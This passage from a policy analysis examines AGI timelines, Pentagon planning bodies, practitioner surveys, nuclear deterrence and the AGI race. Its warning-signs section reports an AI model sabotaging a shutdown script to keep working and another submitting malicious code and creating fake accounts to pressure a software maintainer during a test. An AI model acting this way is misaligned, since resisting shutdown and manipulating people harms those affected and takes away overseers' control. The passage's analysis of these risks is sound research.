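|---|---|---|
| 2031 | $7 billion | $100 billion |
| 2037 | $13 billion | $8 billion |
| 2047 | $23 billion | $18 billion |

Starting too early wastes $5 billion and starting too late costs an extra $93 billion, so starting now is cheaper on average if the chance that AGI arrives in 2031 is above about 5 percent. Officials therefore don't need to agree on whether that chance is 10 percent or 50 percent before starting, because they should start now in either case.

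The two officials do need to settle their disagreement about the chance of AGI in 2031 if early action is dangerous. If the preparations included open planning for strikes on Chinese data centers, starting now might add a 5 percent chance of a crisis that costs $500 billion, an expected loss of $25 billion. Starting now would then make sense only if the chance of AGI in 2031 were above about 31 percent. One official's estimate is above that and the other's is below it, so they would want opposite policies.

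The argument is also weaker when preparation takes experts away from better work. They might otherwise spend those five years fixing the computers that run hospitals and power grids, saving the country $4 billion a year. If those lost savings are included, the chance of AGI in 2031 would have to be above about 26 percent to justify the preparation.

The advice in Chorev and Predd's title to "assume the worst" is also ambiguous. Officials can say they are following it whether they adopt AI quickly because they fear China or test it for longer because they fear AI itself. In its January 2026 AI strategy, the Pentagon wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026), a study of AI provisions in the annual defense bill, quotes this as a sign of how the department is likely to weigh speed against security.

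### The million programmers, 20 months later

In March 2025, Mitre described to senators a model equal to a million programmers from the top 1 percent. Coding agents, which are AI systems that write and test software with little supervision, now fit part of that description.

The quality of AI-written code is still uneven. FrontierCode 2.0, a test run by the coding company Cognition, grades changes to a program on whether its maintainers would accept them. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports a score of 49.1 percent for Fable 5.2, the highest in Anthropic's comparison. A programmer whose colleagues rejected half of her work probably wouldn't be in the top 1 percent, though the test may contain unusually hard tasks.

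Quantity is less of an obstacle, because anyone with enough chips can run more copies of an AI. Dozens of agents directed by one researcher took 11 days to write the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, according to Anthropic's *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (2026). *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a firm that had ordered them to double their output with AI. They submitted twice as many code changes, and the firm didn't later reverse a larger share of them. If the world has 30 million programmers and AI has doubled the output of only one in 30, it has already added as much code as a million ordinary programmers write.

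Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI increased coding activity by up to 180 percent but software releases by only 30 percent, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026). People still have to decide what to build, check it and persuade others to use it.

A good part of what Mitre imagined has therefore happened, but without the overnight announcement. Several companies released the new capacity in stages, and officials could buy and test it along the way. This is a much easier problem than the one he described, but a government that had planned to act on the day of the announcement would not have acted yet.

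Whether AGI has arrived depends heavily on the definition. In November 2026, AI helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers. Under Mitre and Predd's looser definition, someone could reasonably argue that AGI is here.

AGI has not yet arrived under the stricter definition, which covers every intellectual task. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly and colleagues at Google (2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy. The five best models got at least 96 percent right on a single try, but averaged 86 percent when they had to answer correctly across repeated tries and close variants. Nearly three-quarters of the wrong answers came from errors in visual perception. RAND still called AGI hypothetical in November 2026, which is easier to defend under the strict definition than the looser one.

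### When the effects would follow

The gap between code and releases fits an argument that Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) make in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They think the pace of AI's effects will depend more on changes in people and organizations than on AI's capabilities. They still call AI transformative, expect it to keep improving quickly, and take seriously the possibility that it will automate AI research, though they don't assume this would lead to superintelligence. They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones.

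If they are right, the date AGI arrives is the wrong date to use for much defense planning. An army that gets AGI in 2030 but needs eight years to retrain its officers and replace its equipment won't feel most of the effects until 2038. Its rivals would have years to anticipate the change.

But some dangers don't require anyone to reorganize. A few people with one capable model could attack a power company that has never used AI. An AI system could escape control inside the laboratory that built it, before it had any customers. The break-ins of 2026 happened during companies' own tests. If AI began to improve itself rapidly, it could do so inside a single company whose engineers were eager to use it.

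Kapoor and his coauthors partly answer this by calling society's resilience the most neglected defense against AI's risks. But building resilience is itself an organizational change, so slow adoption can leave defenders behind attackers. Their argument is a good reason to be patient about AI's effects on the economy, but also to start defensive work early.

### What practitioners expect

The Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, asked people who work on national security for their own forecasts. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports the answers of 111 respondents, who each answered more than 70 questions between April 30 and July 15, 2026. For timelines, they gave a best guess and early and late dates to show how unsure they were.

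| Question | Answers |
|---|---|
| Best guess for AGI | Median of 2032; 80 percent of respondents said 2035 or earlier |
| Move from AGI to superintelligence | Median of 2038; 20 respondents said never |
| Will reliable warning signs come before AGI? | 39 percent confident, 5 percent very confident, 39 percent skeptical |
| Chance that AI operates outside human control within ten years | Median of 33 percent; the middle half ranged from 15 to 75 percent |
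| Chance that AI causes a catastrophe killing more than 10 million people before 2050 | 26 percent of respondents said at least 10 percent |

The 80 percent is a share of respondents, not the probability of AGI by 2035. Someone whose best guess is 2035 thinks AGI is about as likely to come after 2035 as before. The survey defined AGI strictly, as human-level knowledge and intelligence in all domains, so a looser definition would probably have produced earlier dates. The median falls early in the range that Negele and colleagues consider plausible, and more than three years after the current presidential term ends.

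Eighty-seven percent of the respondents work or have worked for the US government, with a median of ten years' experience. The sample is not representative. The institute invited 350 people through its professional networks and participants' suggestions, and offered $150 for a completed survey. Eighty-five percent of the respondents deal with AI's risks or opportunities in their jobs. The Future of Life Institute, which funded the project and was a partner in it, published a statement in 2025 calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe.

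Tkeshelashvili and colleagues acknowledge that the sample may overrepresent people who think AI is important. The responses are fairly good evidence of what American officials and experts who handle AI policy believe, but weak evidence about the rest of the defense establishment. The respondents' dates are close to those of professional forecasters. The researchers think this is because AI has progressed enough for different groups to notice, though the respondents may simply have read the forecasts.

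One of the main findings is weaker than it sounds. In the foreword, Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general, and Philip Reiner, the institute's chief executive, write that a majority of respondents put the risk of catastrophe at or above the level they find acceptable. Only 56 people gave usable answers to both questions, and that majority is 34 of them (61 percent), fewer than a third of everyone surveyed. Nine of the 34 chose the same range for both answers, so some of those nine might put the risk slightly below their limit.

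Respondents also seem to imagine mostly limited failures. The median respondent saw a one-in-three chance that AI would operate outside human control within a decade, but most gave a mass-casualty catastrophe less than a 10 percent chance over a much longer period. An official planning for loss of control should therefore prepare for many contained incidents as well as one enormous one.

A few respondents rejected the exercise. One wrote, "I don't think AGI/ASI are useful constructs to inform policy", and another argued that the government could improve its capabilities without judging whether AGI was likely.

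### Watching for signs instead of dates

Officials who disagree about when AGI will arrive can still agree on how to respond to certain signs. Intelligence agencies call this approach indications and warning, and *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026) applies it to AI. An indicator is a behavior that would suggest people were losing control of AI, and an indication is documented evidence that the behavior has occurred.

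The seven indicators are scheming, manipulation, deception, self-preservation, acquiring resources without permission, pursuing the wrong goal in new situations, and gradual drift away from safe behavior. Palisade Research found an indication of self-preservation in an experiment where OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown script in 79 of 100 trials so that it could continue its task. Clearer instructions made some models do this less often, but didn't stop it completely.

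The researchers propose five warning levels above a normal baseline.

| Level | Main signs |
|---|---|
| 0, baseline | No indications anywhere |
| 1, low | Indications only in research or controlled tests |
| 2, medium | Isolated incidents in real use, or several studies pointing to the same indicator |
| 3, high | Several incidents in real use with a consistent pattern, or two or more indicators together |
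| 4, severe | Widespread incidents, three or more indicators in one case, strategic concealment, measurable harm |
| 5, emergency | Controls fail, corrections don't work, and harm spreads on a large scale |

The paper leaves open which level applies today. But it reports that all seven indicators have appeared in experiments, academic research and real use, which seems to rule out Levels 0 and 1. It defines an indication very broadly, though, and includes insecure code written by AI assistants, on the grounds that the assistants pursue finished code instead of safe code. People write insecure code too, and few officials would call that a loss of control.

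An incident from July 2026 shows how hard the scale is to apply. During a test by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer, according to the institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026). No harm resulted. An official could call this Level 1 because it happened in a test. But the target was real, and the model combined deception, manipulation and arguably the unauthorized use of outside resources. Three indicators in one case are a sign of Level 4, but it is unclear from the scale whether one such sign is enough.

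The scale also doesn't specify a response for each level. Many survey respondents saw the same gap in government, which has no agreed process for acting on a warning sign. Officials could add responses to the scale, such as requiring developers to report every incident within a day at Level 3 and letting regulators suspend a model at Level 4.

Signs can't replace dates entirely, because some preparations take longer than the warning is likely to last. If a power company needs five years to replace its equipment and Level 3 comes one year before Level 4, the company can't wait for Level 3 to begin. It would be sensible to start slow and harmless work now and save risky or very expensive steps for when the signs appear. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues warn that even this may fail, since future systems could escape control in ways nobody has thought to watch for, or faster than people can react.

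The scale also wouldn't detect AGI that did what its owners wanted. Its level could stay at zero while an obedient Chinese system transformed the balance of power. Defense planners therefore need separate signs of capability, such as an AI system that runs a long research project without help.

### What Washington has done

Congress has ordered the Pentagon to plan for AGI. Senator Mike Rounds chaired the hearing at which RAND's Mitre testified, according to the Senate Armed Services Committee's transcript, *To Receive Testimony on Harnessing Artificial Intelligence Cyber Capabilities* (2025). Four months later, Rounds introduced a Senate bill (2025) to create an Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee. This sequence is one of the better clues that RAND's work reached lawmakers, though Rounds may have had the idea anyway.

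A law enacted that December, *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535* (U.S. Congress, 2025), required the secretary of defense to establish a similar body, the Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee, by April 1, 2026. The deputy secretary of defense and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff lead it, and its members include the second-ranking officers of the armed services. The committee must write a policy for AI systems that "approach or achieve" AGI, study rivals' progress toward AGI, and examine how commanders could override such systems.

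Congress didn't give a date for AGI and told the committee to consider several time horizons. It also didn't define AGI, as Lawfare points out, so committee members could disagree about whether AGI already exists.

In a March 2026 letter to the Pentagon, Senator Jim Banks used much the same reasoning as Chorev and Predd. He wrote that nobody knows whether progress will be fast or slow, so the department should prepare for both. His office published the letter in *Banks Outlines Priorities for Pentagon's U.S.—China AI Strategy* (2026). He wanted the committee to ask whether AI could improve itself quickly enough to give one country an enduring lead, and whether power use, cooling equipment or shipments of chips would reveal a secret Chinese project. He also asked for a staff briefing within 60 days.

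As of June 30, no public document showed whether the Pentagon had set up the committee or whether it had met, according to Basumallik and colleagues. The law doesn't require the Pentagon to announce either. It provides no dedicated staff or budget and requires only one meeting every three months, so the committee might meet just three or four times before its report to Congress is due on January 31, 2027. Basumallik and colleagues worry that busy leaders will delegate the work to subordinates, who will produce a report but leave the hard disagreements for later. An amendment filed in June in the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) proposed a separate "AGI Preparedness Initiative" within the Pentagon's AI office.

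The administration now uses the term "super intelligence." On September 29, the White House announced a "super intelligence" executive order and an agreement with industry (Robles, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*, 2026). President Trump then named four officials to lead a Super Intelligence Force, which has no statutory authority (Stan, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*, 2026). At its first meeting, on October 15, the group set up protocols, committees and a study of risks (Reuters, *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews*, 2026).

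In November, the Pentagon renamed its AI office the Super Intelligence Office. Its existing programs, including the Maven Smart System used for targeting, continue as before, according to Newsroom America's *Department of War Renames CDAO as Super Intelligence Office* (2026). The new name therefore isn't evidence that the Pentagon thinks superintelligence has arrived, and it makes official statements about timing harder to interpret. *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (Vincent, 2026) reports that experts have urged the office to tell the public more about its work, as it did under its old name.

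The law requires the Pentagon to publish the unclassified part of the steering committee's report, which could show when its leaders assume AGI will come. The committee expires on December 31, 2027, about four years before the median year that practitioners gave for AGI in the institute's survey.

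## How much the frameworks assume being first decides

The claim that the first state with AGI would prevail depends on five premises. It assumes that AGI has a threshold governments can recognize, and that the leader keeps its advantage despite copying and theft. It also assumes that the leader turns AGI into usable power before its rivals catch up, that this power overcomes nuclear retaliation and other countermeasures, and that the leader keeps control of its system.

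A state could gain a great deal from AGI even if some of these premises were false. But its lead would be overwhelming and lasting only if the last four were true, and without a recognizable threshold it is hard to say who came first. Few frameworks discuss all five premises.

| Premise | Accept it | Vary it or leave it open | Doubt it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognizable threshold | Abraham and colleagues, whose race ends when AGI arrives | Stokes, who warns that his phases could blur | Mitre and Predd; Mazarr |
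| Lead survives copying | RAND's New '90s scenario | RAND's eight scenarios as a set; the Ottawa exercise | Jackson, who expects rivals to try to break a monopoly |
| Quick conversion into power | Aschenbrenner; Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang | Mitre and Predd, who list both sudden and slow effects | Stokes; Ding |
| Power overcomes retaliation and countermeasures | Aschenbrenner; Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang | Mitre and Predd | RAND's warfare study, for familiar kinds of fighting |
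| Leader keeps control | RAND's New '90s scenario | RAND's eight scenarios as a set; Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang | Cass-Beggs and da Mota |

RAND and Perry World House, a University of Pennsylvania research center, published the closest debate about these premises in a September 2025 volume on the AGI race. Its contributors don't agree on what AGI is or when it will arrive. Miles Brundage predicts that by the end of 2027 computers will do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe think AGI could emerge around the early to mid-2030s. Karl Mueller doesn't expect it before the 2030s, and Sarah Kreps puts it 15 to 30 years away. James Fearon thinks his conclusions mostly hold whenever it arrives.

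### A threshold and a lead that lasts

The best reason to expect a threshold is self-improvement. If AI began to do AI research much faster than people can, a laboratory that reached that point in March could have a far better system by June. A rival only three months behind would then face a system quite unlike its own. So far, AI has become much better at coding and mathematics than at interpreting images, and several companies have improved their models in stages. This is evidence against a threshold and fits Mazarr's expectation of many small steps, though years of gradual progress can't rule out a later jump.

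How long a lead would last depends partly on how easily others can copy the technology. Vaynman and Volpe expect the major powers to reach each milestone too close together for anyone to exploit the gap. Their main example is the Chinese company DeepSeek, which built competitive models despite American limits on chip sales. They also expect the leader to be unsure how long its lead will last, which should discourage drastic action. Theft could also shorten a lead. Mueller suggests that Chinese leaders might be content to let Americans reach AGI first, and then to steal the results and put them to better use.

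In *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, Govind Pimpale, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, writes that a larger lead could develop. Pimpale suspects that the leading laboratories are so close together largely because researchers change jobs and take secrets with them, which governments could restrict. Better AI would also help its owner build the next system, so a small lead might grow. A thief would still need chips to run a stolen model, so a country is more likely to keep a lasting lead in the amount of AI it can run than in the quality of its best model.

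### Six months ahead, two years to use it

Suppose country A reaches AGI in January 2030 and country B reaches it in July. Each then needs time to test the system, build weapons and retrain its forces, so the value of A's six-month lead depends partly on how long each country takes.

| A's conversion time | B's conversion time | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 3 months | A is ready in April 2030, three months before B has AGI |
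| 24 months | 24 months | A is ready in January 2032, when B has had AGI for 18 months |
| 24 months | 15 months | B is ready in October 2031, three months before A |

When both countries need 24 months, A still finishes six months ahead, in January 2032. But by then B only has to be able to deter an attack, not match A's forces, and it has had a year and a half of AGI to help it find a way. A's lead therefore gives it little advantage unless the lead has grown in the meantime.

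Fearon explains why turning AGI into military power could take years. AGI might design a superb swarm of drones, but someone still has to build the factories and make thousands of small decisions about production and training. People and departments disagree about these decisions and keep information from one another, and a more intelligent computer doesn't remove their conflicts of interest. He thinks the greatest military advantage may go to whichever country uses AGI to make its defense industry far more efficient, which probably depends more on the country's government and politics than on its AI.

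Some uses need much less conversion. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace told 80,000 Hours in March 2026 that a state could use AI to analyze the satellite images and intercepted signals it already collects, without building anything new and possibly without its rivals noticing. Even then, he expects testing, new doctrine and approval by political leaders to take longer than the technical breakthrough. Quick conversion is more plausible for intelligence and hacking than for anything that must be manufactured.

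### Defeating a secure second strike

Fearon compares war between great powers before 1945 to a wrestling match, in which size, strength and skill decide the winner. A conflict between nuclear powers is more like an auction. Each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, and the side that cares more can outbid a stronger opponent. North Korea has 7 percent as many people as the United States and a tiny economy, yet the United States can't safely invade it, and still couldn't if AGI made the American economy ten times larger.

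For this reason, Fearon thinks neither wonder weapons nor a wider shift in the balance of power is likely enough to justify an intensive arms race or a preemptive attack. He worries more that AGI could help small groups make biological weapons or spread propaganda that destroys public trust.

Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology and national security official, told 80,000 Hours that to defeat a second strike, AI would have to help an attacker destroy all of a rival's nuclear weapons, cut off the orders to use them, or shoot down whatever the rival launched.

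To destroy the whole arsenal, an attacker would have to find, at the same time, every submarine at sea. Radar hardly works underwater, the search area covers tens of millions of square miles, and modern submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide. AI could combine faint signals from sonar, magnetic detectors, underwater drones and satellites that look for wakes. But one missed submarine could carry as many as 200 warheads, and the defender could jam the sensors or play recordings of submarines as decoys.

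The danger has some basis in history. From the 1960s to the 1980s, the US Navy tracked Soviet submarines fairly well, partly because they had to pass through the waters between Greenland, Iceland and Britain. The tracking was never good enough to make a disarming strike possible.

Missiles on trucks look easier to find, because AI is well suited to searching many images for a known vehicle. An AI system could greatly reduce the area an attacker would have to bomb. But the countermeasures are cheap and don't require AI as good as America's. China or Russia could hang netting over roads, build dummy launchers or drive the real ones faster.

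Cyberattacks on command networks are the hardest possibility to assess. An attacker can't test its software on the real network without seeming to start a war, and its model of the network may be wrong because the network is secret. Some forces can also retaliate without new orders. British submarines carry a letter from the prime minister that may tell the commander what to do if a nuclear attack has destroyed the country. The Soviet Union built Perimeter to launch a retaliatory strike if an attack destroyed its leadership.

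Missile defenses would have to pick out and hit warheads among cheap decoys in less than 30 minutes. AI could help, but a rival could manipulate its own missile tests so that the AI learned the wrong patterns. Even a perfect missile shield wouldn't stop a nuclear torpedo such as Russia's Poseidon or a bomb smuggled into a port.

### The case that AI could do it

Pimpale (2026) argues in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* that nuclear arsenals have been protected by the cost of attacking them rather than by physical limits. If AI did most of the engineering, a country could afford satellites to track the submarines and trucks that carry nuclear missiles, underwater drones to follow the submarines, and enough interceptors to stop any missiles that survived its attack. More accurate missiles could also carry much smaller warheads, which might reduce deaths from millions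 to tens of thousands. He thinks leaders would find such an attack easier to accept.

In Pimpale's longer analysis, the attack comes without warning in peacetime, when China and Russia keep their mobile launchers in garrisons and most of their submarines in port. The attacker therefore has to find only a handful of submarines at sea. Missiles from the attacker's submarines near the coast could arrive in under ten minutes, while the victim's leaders would need at least 15 to assess the attack and order a response. Thousands of interceptors on the ground and about 100,000 in space would shoot down any missiles the victim still launched.

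The United States now has 44 interceptors, each with a 55 percent chance of success, according to Pimpale. If it fired four at each incoming missile, it could take on 11 missiles and would have about a 63 percent chance of stopping them all, assuming each interceptor succeeds or fails independently. The plan therefore depends on a huge drop in prices.

In Pimpale's example, a nuclear missile costs $1 million and the interceptor needed to stop it costs $10 million, so the country building missiles wins the spending contest. If AI cut the interceptor's price to $100,000, the defending country would win instead. But that would be a hundredfold cut, and he forecasts a tenfold cut for the mid-2030s, which would only make the prices equal.

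The rival's costs would probably fall as well. Suppose AI steadily cuts military costs to a tenth over nine years, and the rival is always seven months behind. After nine years, the interceptor costs $1 million and the rival's missile costs about $116,000, so the country building interceptors still has a cost disadvantage of more than eight to one.

Pimpale estimates the current American lead in AI at seven months. He thinks a country would need two to five years to build a disarming capability once its lead was large enough, so his case requires a much larger lead than anyone has today. The attacker would also need surprise, which would be difficult while launching 100,000 interceptors. If China saw them going up, it could send more submarines to sea and disperse its trucks. Pimpale suggests that an attacker could disguise orbiting nuclear weapons as a space data center, but concedes that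 spies might expose the scheme.

Winter-Levy and Lalwani have the better argument if progress is gradual enough for rivals to respond. They accept that a very fast takeoff could change their conclusion, so they want nuclear and AI experts to work together now and governments to check their nuclear systems for weaknesses that advanced AI could exploit.

### What nuclear weapons don't protect

How much AI would have to achieve also depends on how much damage a government would accept. Suppose a rival has 300 warheads and an AI-assisted strike destroys 295. Most academic deterrence theorists would consider this a failure, because the remaining five could kill millions. But US policy has long included trying to limit the damage from a nuclear war, on the view that losing two cities is very different from losing 20. A president who held that view might need much less from AI before considering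 a strike, so China would have more reason to fear an attack.

Deterrence also protects only what a country cares about enough to risk nuclear war. In *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, Goldstein and Salib (2025) argue that if the United States lost the AGI race but kept its deterrent, it could still defend its own territory. But it probably couldn't credibly threaten nuclear war over Chinese expansion in the South China Sea, and China could win more proxy wars elsewhere. Countries without nuclear weapons, such as Canada and Germany, could lose much more, because they rely on allies to risk nuclear war for them.

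A country with AGI might also get its way without giving its rival a clear moment to retaliate. For example, it could become the only supplier of essential software or gradually influence what the rival's citizens believe. Winter-Levy doubts that this would bring dominance, because economic and cyber pressure has rarely made nuclear-armed states concede on matters they care about. The United States and South Korea together have a thousandfold economic advantage over North Korea and still can't coerce it. But North Korea is unusually isolated, and a country that depends on trade and foreign software might be easier to pressure.

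### Keeping control of the winning system

The best reason to think a leading government would stay in control of its AI is that a comfortable lead would give it time to test the AI and fix dangerous faults. Brundage argues that competition uses up this time. Companies used to hold some finished models back for many months, but by 2025 they typically gave outside testers only days or weeks. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each had a policy that let it relax its safeguards if competitors relaxed theirs.

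A system that improved itself within weeks would be more likely to advance before rivals could respond with theft, factories or nuclear countermeasures, but also before its owner could finish testing its safety. Anyone who thinks a sudden takeoff would make AGI decisive should therefore be less confident that the winning government would still be in charge.

Even an obedient AI system might obey someone other than the state. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, whom Fearon cites, warn that a head of state, military official or company leader could create an AI workforce loyal to one person. The first country to have AGI could then lose its government to a coup.

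### Whether danger peaks before AGI or during the race

Kreps thinks the most dangerous time is the period before AGI, when governments can't tell what their rivals are capable of. She compares it to the years from 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union faced crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. Moving faster would shorten this period, but it would be safer only if governments could follow each other's progress, for instance through published test results and data centers' electricity use.

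Kreps also hopes that governments could use AGI to simulate how a blockade or sanctions would look to the other side. But Fearon argues in the same volume that great-power crises are rare and differ from one another, so leaders would have little evidence that a simulation's forecasts were right.

Brundage sees the race itself as the main danger, partly because it leaves governments too little time to understand what is happening. He fears a "flash war", in which automated systems escalate a clash before people can stop it. He also fears preemptive attacks, terrorists aided by AI and a loss of control.

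Whether Kreps or Brundage is right depends on how much racing shortens development and how much it raises the annual risk of war. Suppose, using invented numbers, that slow development takes 20 years and brings a 1 percent risk of war each year, for a total risk of about 18 percent. If racing takes five years and doubles the annual risk, the total falls to about 10 percent and Kreps is right. If racing raises the annual risk to 5 percent over the same five years, the total is about 23 percent and Brundage is right.

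Their different timelines matter too. If Brundage is right about 2027, racing could shorten the wait by only a few months, so it would add danger for little benefit. Kreps's argument also relies on openness, which is hard to sustain once governments believe that the winner will dominate the loser, because each then has a strong reason to hide its progress.

### How a false belief can cause a conflict

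Mueller argues that the stability of the race depends more on what leaders believe AGI can do than on what it can actually do. Suppose a preventive attack on American data centers would do China 20 units of harm, while domination by an American AGI would do it 100. If the attack were sure to prevent domination, it would make sense to Chinese leaders who put the chance of domination above 20 percent. If they believed the chance was 30 percent when it was really 2 percent, they would accept 20 units of harm to avoid an expected 2.

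Preparations short of an attack are also dangerous. Pimpale expects that governments worried about their deterrents would build more warheads, shorten the time for decisions and rely more on launching at the first warning. They could do this before anyone built the systems he describes. Goldstein and Salib think governments might also let more people order a launch or set up automatic retaliation. Such steps would make an accidental nuclear war more likely even if AI never found a submarine.

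Belief in a race can also help create one. In a 2025 essay in The Wire China, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke argued that China did not appear to be racing toward AGI. They wrote that its leaders were mainly promoting the use of AI to develop the economy, with no sign of a giant national AGI project. The Jamestown Foundation's research on AGI targets in Chinese policy suggests that officials are more interested in AGI than the essay indicates. If Chinese leaders concluded from American speeches that AGI would bring dominance, they might start the race described in those speeches.

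Mueller describes three ways to prevent an attack: making it likely to fail, threatening retaliation and making peace more attractive. These can conflict, because hardening data centers against attack, as in the Rideout strategy, might alarm China. Threats do little against sabotage nobody can trace. He advises the leading country not to oversell AGI's military power, but concedes that companies seeking investment have more influence on expectations than the government.

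An agreement could calm these fears, but Vaynman and Volpe think traditional arms control won't work. Military and civilian AI are so alike that inspectors could tell them apart only by examining code and data that governments and companies want to keep secret. They propose an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies that would make military AI recognizable, for instance with digital watermarks or separate chips. They acknowledge that the cartel is possible only if being first doesn't bring a massive advantage. Even a false belief that it does could prevent the agreement.

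Leaders may be more cautious than these arguments suggest. Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that they know what a nuclear war would be like, whereas a world where a rival has AGI is much harder to picture. The United States also didn't attack the Soviet Union during the years when only the United States had nuclear weapons. Both points make a deliberate nuclear strike seem unlikely, but they are less reassuring about secret sabotage or accidents.

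### National security and international security

Aschenbrenner argues, in a position he calls "AGI realism", that superintelligence is a matter of national security and that the United States must lead. Critics think this confuses American security with international security. A large American lead might make the United States safer for a while, but other countries could see it as a threat and respond by arming, siding with China or sabotaging American laboratories. If there were no sharp break between advanced AI and superintelligence, rivals would keep catching up, and the United States might have to keep threatening force to preserve its lead.

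Critics also doubt that a technological lead would let Washington run the world. After the Soviet Union collapsed, the United States had no military equal, yet it couldn't stop India and Pakistan from testing nuclear weapons in 1998. Winter-Levy makes a similar point about Vietnam and the Taliban, which both outlasted an American military with far better technology.

The best reply is that some country will probably lead, and that the world would be safer if that country were a democracy rather than an authoritarian state. American power helped support the system that limits the spread of nuclear weapons, which benefited many other countries. A clear leader might also have time for safety work that two equal rivals wouldn't have. The 1990s aren't a fair test, because the United States had no technology then that could disarm a nuclear rival.

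This reply is a good argument against falling far behind China, but a much weaker one for seeking the largest possible lead, since each increase could frighten rivals further without giving Washington more control over its own AI. It also depends on the United States using its power with restraint, which no other country could enforce if American AGI could disarm every rival.
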